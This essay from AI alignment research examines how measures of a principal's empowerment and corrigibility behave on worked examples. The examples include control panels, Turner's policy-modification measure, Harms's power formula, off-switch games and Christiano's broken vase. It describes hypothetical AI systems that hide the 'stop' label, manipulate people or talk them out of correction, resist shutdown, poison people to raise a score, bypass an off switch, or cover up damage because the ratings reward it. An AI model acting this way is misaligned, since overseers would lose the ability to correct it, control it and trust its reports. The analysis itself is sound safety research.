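Noisy choice doesn't affect capacity either. It does affect effective empowerment, but the wrong page scores higher. Once the state is known, the long manual page yields 0.43 bits and the short one 0.13, because people who make more mistakes are harder to predict. Goal-attainment capability counts mistakes as failures, so under that measure the assistant still has a motive to hide information, as it did with long menus.

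The two measures also differ in whether the effort of aligning beliefs matters. Capacity includes the best case, in which the person lets the rover work, so their doubts about the sensor don't lower the score and the assistant has no reason to address them. An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment capability has to predict the override. It would have a reason to explain the sensor if it could do so quickly. Otherwise, it would have a reason to leave out where it took the reading.

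## Using the measure for correcting an AI system

An assistant that raises a general score for what its principal can influence may teach them a lot, but not how to correct the assistant.

### Eight buttons and one press

Suppose an assistant has a control panel with eight unlabeled buttons. Each makes it behave differently, and one makes it stop. The assistant is deleting the wrong files, and the person has time to press only one button. They think every arrangement of the buttons is equally likely. The example is invented, and its figures were calculated by hand.

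The buttons lead to eight different behaviors, so state empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Belief-averaged empowerment is 0 bits, because as far as the person knows, every button is equally likely to produce any of the eight behaviors. Each button they learn about becomes a separate option, while the rest remain interchangeable and together count as one. A person who knows what k buttons do therefore has belief-averaged empowerment of log₂(k + 1) bits, for any k up to six, since learning what a seventh button does reveals the eighth by elimination.

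| Labels the person knows | Belief-averaged empowerment | Chance of stopping the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 12.5% |
| "Stop" only | 1 bit | 100% |
| One other label | 1 bit | 14% |
| Six other labels | 2.81 bits | 50% |
| "Stop" and five others | 2.81 bits | 100% |
| All eight | 3 bits | 100% |

The score depends on how many labels the person knows, not on which ones. Knowing only the "stop" label is worth 1 bit, the same as knowing only the label for changing the font. Knowing six labels but not "stop" is worth almost three times as much, but a person who knows those six will stop the assistant only half the time.

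An assistant with unlimited time would still label every button, since that gives the maximum of 3 bits. But it may leave "stop" unlabeled when time is short or when it has some other reason to do so. This omission also reduces empowerment less as the panel grows. On a panel with 1,000 buttons, a person who can't tell "stop" from one other button loses log₂(1000/999), or 0.0014 bits.

The last column of the table, goal-attainment capability for the single goal of stopping, separates these cases. But individual power, which combines all eight goals, is 2.70 bits for anyone who knows six labels, whether or not "stop" is one of them. The designer has to decide that stopping matters more than changing the font and give it more weight.

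Labels also only help people who can act on them. Alignment researchers have discussed an extreme case in which someone owns a control panel for the universe and has all the information needed to operate it, but isn't clever enough to use it. The owner could do anything in principle, but most of the buttons they are likely to press would make things worse.

### Influence over the assistant's policy

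Pressing a button changes what the assistant does next. In 2020, Turner devised a measure of how much a person can change the AI's whole policy:

policy-modification corrigibility = max over p(π_H) of I(π_H now; π_AI at a later time),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. Here π_H is the person's policy and π_AI is the AI's. The maximum covers only policies that the person could think of, much as Turner had suggested in his comment on Du's assistant. An AI that jumps left whenever the person jumps left gets no credit for it, because its policy of copying them never changes.

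In Turner's example, a person and an AI are choosing whether to paint a room red or blue, and the person can enter any new policy for the AI at a terminal. If the AI immediately disables the terminal or always forces a color, its corrigibility is minimal. The AI can also manipulate the person, with some chance of overriding their choice. Suppose the terminal accepts only the AI's current policy and one replacement, and manipulation blocks half of all replacements. This channel is the same as the panel with the faulty button B, so manipulation lowers its capacity from 1 bit to 0.322 bits.

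Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the person could ignore it if they tried. Turner separates persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the result still depends on what the person wants. After honest persuasion, people who like red shoes buy red shoes and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones. If everybody buys red shoes regardless of which color they like, somebody has manipulated them. In the painting example, though, Turner simply specifies which of the AI's actions are manipulative. One commenter objected that a real designer would need a definition of manipulation, and that the AI would be free to do anything the definition missed.

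Turner also points out that an AI can score high without being correctable in any useful sense. It could adopt the opposite of whatever policy the person enters, or let them change its behavior only in situations that will never arise. If every color scheme counts as a different policy, an AI that offers 1,024 color schemes scores 10 bits, while an AI with only a working stop button scores 1. The commenter added that an AI maximizing this measure would have a reason to offer irrelevant changes first, because an important change might prevent it from offering any more. Turner replied that he was quantifying one aspect of corrigibility, not proposing a solution. He considers the measure unsafe for a smart AI to optimize.

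People can think of a policy without knowing what it will do, as with the levers in the cockpit. If each of the eight buttons installs a different policy, the score is 3 bits whether or not the buttons are labeled. The commenter's example was a person locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI but needs a password. Someone who doesn't know the password could still type the right characters, so the designer has to decide whether typing them is a policy the person could think of.

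### Making correction the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, training AI models with the single overriding goal of empowering a designated principal to understand, guide, modify and control them. An AI with any other goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, but one whose only goal is to keep the principal in control serves that goal by obeying a command to shut down.

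The principal has to be able to understand the AI's design, goals and actions, and the consequences of those actions. To help with this, the AI should volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws in a form the principal can follow. It should also ask for advice before doing anything irreversible or ambiguous. This requirement would give an assistant a reason to mention the misdirected invoices, which none of the capacities did. But Potham and Harms don't give a formula for how well a principal understands something.

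Short stories that could also serve as training material illustrate the idea. In one, an AI finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal left it open on purpose. If the AI closes the door by mistake, the principal can warm the food up later, but if it wrongly leaves the door open, the food spoils for good. So the AI closes the door and then tells the principal, in case they had an urgent reason for leaving it open.

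Potham and Harms also want certification programs to ensure that principals have technical competence, ethical grounding and the ability to make decisions. An operator could learn from certification which of the eight buttons means "stop", but would still depend on the assistant or some other monitor to find out that the assistant started deleting the wrong files this morning.

So far this is a research plan without results. It covers five families of training methods and would test them on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

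### The formula that rewarded ruin

One of the five methods would reward an AI according to a mathematical measure of corrigibility. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had drafted such a measure in 2024. It starts from a definition of the principal's power:

power = average of v(outcome when the person acts on v) − average of v(outcome when the person acts on v′).

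Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and v(outcome) is how good the outcome is according to v. In both averages, everything except the person's action responds as if the person's values were v′. An AI therefore gets no credit for reading people's faces to learn what they want while ignoring what they tell it.

Harms illustrates this with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring what she ordered, her power rises to about 57. If they read her body language and always bring her favorite, whatever she orders, her power is 0.

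Alice's power under this formula also depends on what she knows, though Harms doesn't use it this way. Suppose the servants are obedient but the menu is in a foreign language, and she has confused the words for pizza and broccoli. Her power is then about −54, by hand calculation. If she can't read the menu at all and orders at random, it is 0. Like goal-attainment capability, this formula gives a lower score to a false belief than to ignorance.

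The full corrigibility score multiplies the AI's increase in the principal's power by a number between 0 and 1, which falls as the principal's values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms included this factor to prevent brainwashing, but acknowledged that it would also discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy. It could even stop the AI from protecting the principal against manipulation by someone else, because that manipulation would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

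Adding up the score over time may give the AI a reason to refuse to shut down. In a model where the principal makes a single decision, the AI shuts down when told to. But when the principal has many decisions still to make, shutting down deprives the principal's future selves of an obedient assistant.

Harms later found a worse flaw. The measure subtracts the second average, so the AI can increase power by making that average smaller. Harms gives the argument in general form, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose people want either pizza or broccoli, with equal probability, and value their favorite at 1 and the other dish at 0. The AI can also serve poison, which everyone values at −10. The AI knows both what people want and what they order.

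| The AI's rule | First average | Second average | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve what the person orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serve poison if the order matches what they want, and otherwise serve the order | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The second rule scores 5.5 and the first only 0.5. Real people usually order what they want, so this AI would poison nearly all of them. It would obey only in the hypothetical cases where someone's order doesn't match their values.

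Dropping the second average removes the incentive in this example. But Harms worries that the repaired formula would encourage an AI to follow typical human values whenever an instruction was ambiguous, and perhaps to gather power until the ambiguity was resolved. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the problem, which is a good reason to test any proposed measure on a simple case, such as one with two dishes, before using it to train an AI.

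Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but he has become less confident that developers could reach it by fixing one flaw at a time. Two AI systems can behave almost alike even though turning one into the other would require a different architecture. Tests can also become less useful as developers use them, just as an engine may stop making an alarming noise while the fault remains. Engineers discover the remaining fault by running the engine, but doing the same with a sufficiently powerful AI could cause irreversible damage.

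### When more information means less deference

An AI that shares its principal's goal may still not always let the principal use its off switch. In the original off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the principal knows everything the AI knows and also knows their own preferences. If the principal is rational, the AI loses nothing by waiting for their decision. Garber and colleagues changed the game so that each side sees only part of the situation. In their version, both sides get the same payoff, and the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the principal to allow or stop the action.

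In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| The person's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

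If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. An AI that maximizes the shared payoff therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

An AI that maximizes the person's state empowerment would instead always wait, because if the output is whether the code runs, waiting gives the person 1 bit and acting gives them 0. But it would have no reason to tell the person which code it had written, so a person on version 1.0 would keep stopping legacy code that would have been worth 3 to them. If the AI waits and says which code it has written, the average rises to 2 by hand calculation, and the person still makes the final decision every time.

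Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the AI can send the person everything it has observed, the two have a best pair of policies in which the AI always defers. If the person can instead send the AI everything they have observed, the two have a best pair in which the AI never defers, because it can now make the decision itself. Whether the off switch stays in use can therefore depend on which side receives the information.

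Partial improvements can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the example, the person's system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, again with equal probability, and the code is type A or type B.

| The person's system | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the AI does best by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B, which raises the average to 1.33. The better-informed person loses the chance to stop type A, even though it does harm on version 1.1.

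Part of the explanation is that the person can now learn something from the AI's choice to wait. A person who knows the AI's policy can tell from its question that the code is type B, then allow it on version 1.1 and stop it on version 1.0. If the AI always waited, the person wouldn't know the type, and the best average would be 1.17. But Garber and colleagues find the same effect, with the AI deferring less, even when people don't draw any conclusions from its choice to wait.

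The paper also proves that an AI can defer less when it has less information, or when it gains a limited ability to send messages. The proofs show that such cases exist, but whether they are common outside the model is an open question. The model covers a single decision, gives the AI and the person exactly the same payoff, and assumes that asking the person doesn't reduce it. In practice, a reviewer can't assume that an AI will defer more to a better-informed person. They have to check whether the person still gets to decide, separately from whether the results improve.

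### Information that changes what people want

So far we have assumed that telling someone the truth changes how they pursue their goals, but not the goals themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modeled on the human brain, sees a serious problem with this assumption. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and easy to influence, and that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. He doubts that any principled boundary separates informing people from manipulating them.

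People usually think they can tell advice from manipulation. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most would say that Bob was the real cause. Byrnes argues that this judgment depends on treating a person's free will as a starting point with no causes of its own. An AI that predicts people well would see that their decisions all have earlier causes, including what the AI tells them. It could then push people toward its own ends while describing this to itself as helpful advice, much as people do.

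The objection is weak in the case of the eight buttons. The statement "The third button stops the assistant" is true or false, and hearing it need not change what a person wants. Someone who replied to Byrnes made a similar point about Bob's lie. The lie creates a false belief that leads the other person to serve Bob's preferences instead of their own, and one can describe that without any theory of free will.

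This objection is much stronger when the assistant discusses whether the person should stop it. Suppose the assistant describes, truthfully and at length, everything the person would lose, and they decide not to press the button. Their capability to stop it is still 1, because they would succeed if they tried. Turner's measure doesn't fall either, since they could have ignored the argument. An assistant that maximized either measure but also had a task to finish could talk the person out of every correction without lowering its score.

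Harms replied that his stopgap would prevent the AI from changing a person's underlying values, but not their plans. Telling someone that a store is closed would be allowed, because it only changes their plan to go there. The stopgap would prevent the AI from telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs, which may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated his case on this point, but he still has no idea how to train an AI of the kind he studies to respect such an abstract distinction. The distinction can also be hard to apply, because someone who learns how pigs live might say that they always cared about suffering but hadn't known the facts.

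Another possibility is an AI that gives people relevant information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes objects that such an AI would be a poor teacher, because to explain something unfamiliar it has to care whether the listener understands, notice where they are confused and try again. A commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, whatever they conclude from it.

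This suggestion fits the control panel well. A designer can ask people which button stops the assistant and reward the assistant when they answer correctly, whether or not they press the button. The designer can also test whether people understand the arguments for and against stopping. This removes the direct reward for changing a person's mind, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because the assistant can still influence the decision by choosing which arguments to teach.

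### Noticing and taking back control

A precise boundary may be unnecessary, for a reason that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave in a different discussion. His argument is about people who want to be informed and in control, and who act to regain both when they start to lose them.

He imagines an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It can tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a matching vase and tell many lies to support the deception. The owner likes each option less than the one before. But if they rate the AI on what they can see, the complete cover-up gets the best rating because nothing seems wrong. The highly rated behaviors therefore form two separate groups, with badly rated ones in between.

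Christiano thinks this gap makes corrigibility easier to define. If small deceptions usually fail and people respond to them, almost any reasonable definition will distinguish honest reporting from the elaborate cover-up. A rough, human-level sense of "informed and in control" may then be enough, even for a very capable AI.

The gap depends on how often people find out. Suppose, with invented ratings, that an honest report about the vase earns 8 out of 10, a successful cover-up earns 10, and a failed one earns 0. Hiding the damage has a lower expected rating than honesty only if the owner discovers it more than 20% of the time. If the AI is caught only 5% of the time, hiding the damage has an expected rating of 9.5, so the ratings favor deception.

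Christiano says that nobody can yet define a space of behaviors in which the two groups are disconnected, and he doesn't expect training to reliably keep an AI in the honest group. Other researchers asked whether the groups would stay disconnected given the many kinds of behavior possible in the real world, where an AI might find a path from one group to the other that never earns a bad rating.

Byrnes worries about an AI that gradually shifts people's norms toward its own goals, perhaps unintentionally. Each step would look acceptable by the standards people held at the time, so they would see nothing to correct. Christiano's argument is much stronger for broken vases and misdirected invoices, where a person who learns what happened will object. For these cases, his argument also suggests measuring how often people discover a problem that the assistant didn't report, and whether they can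 still correct it by then.
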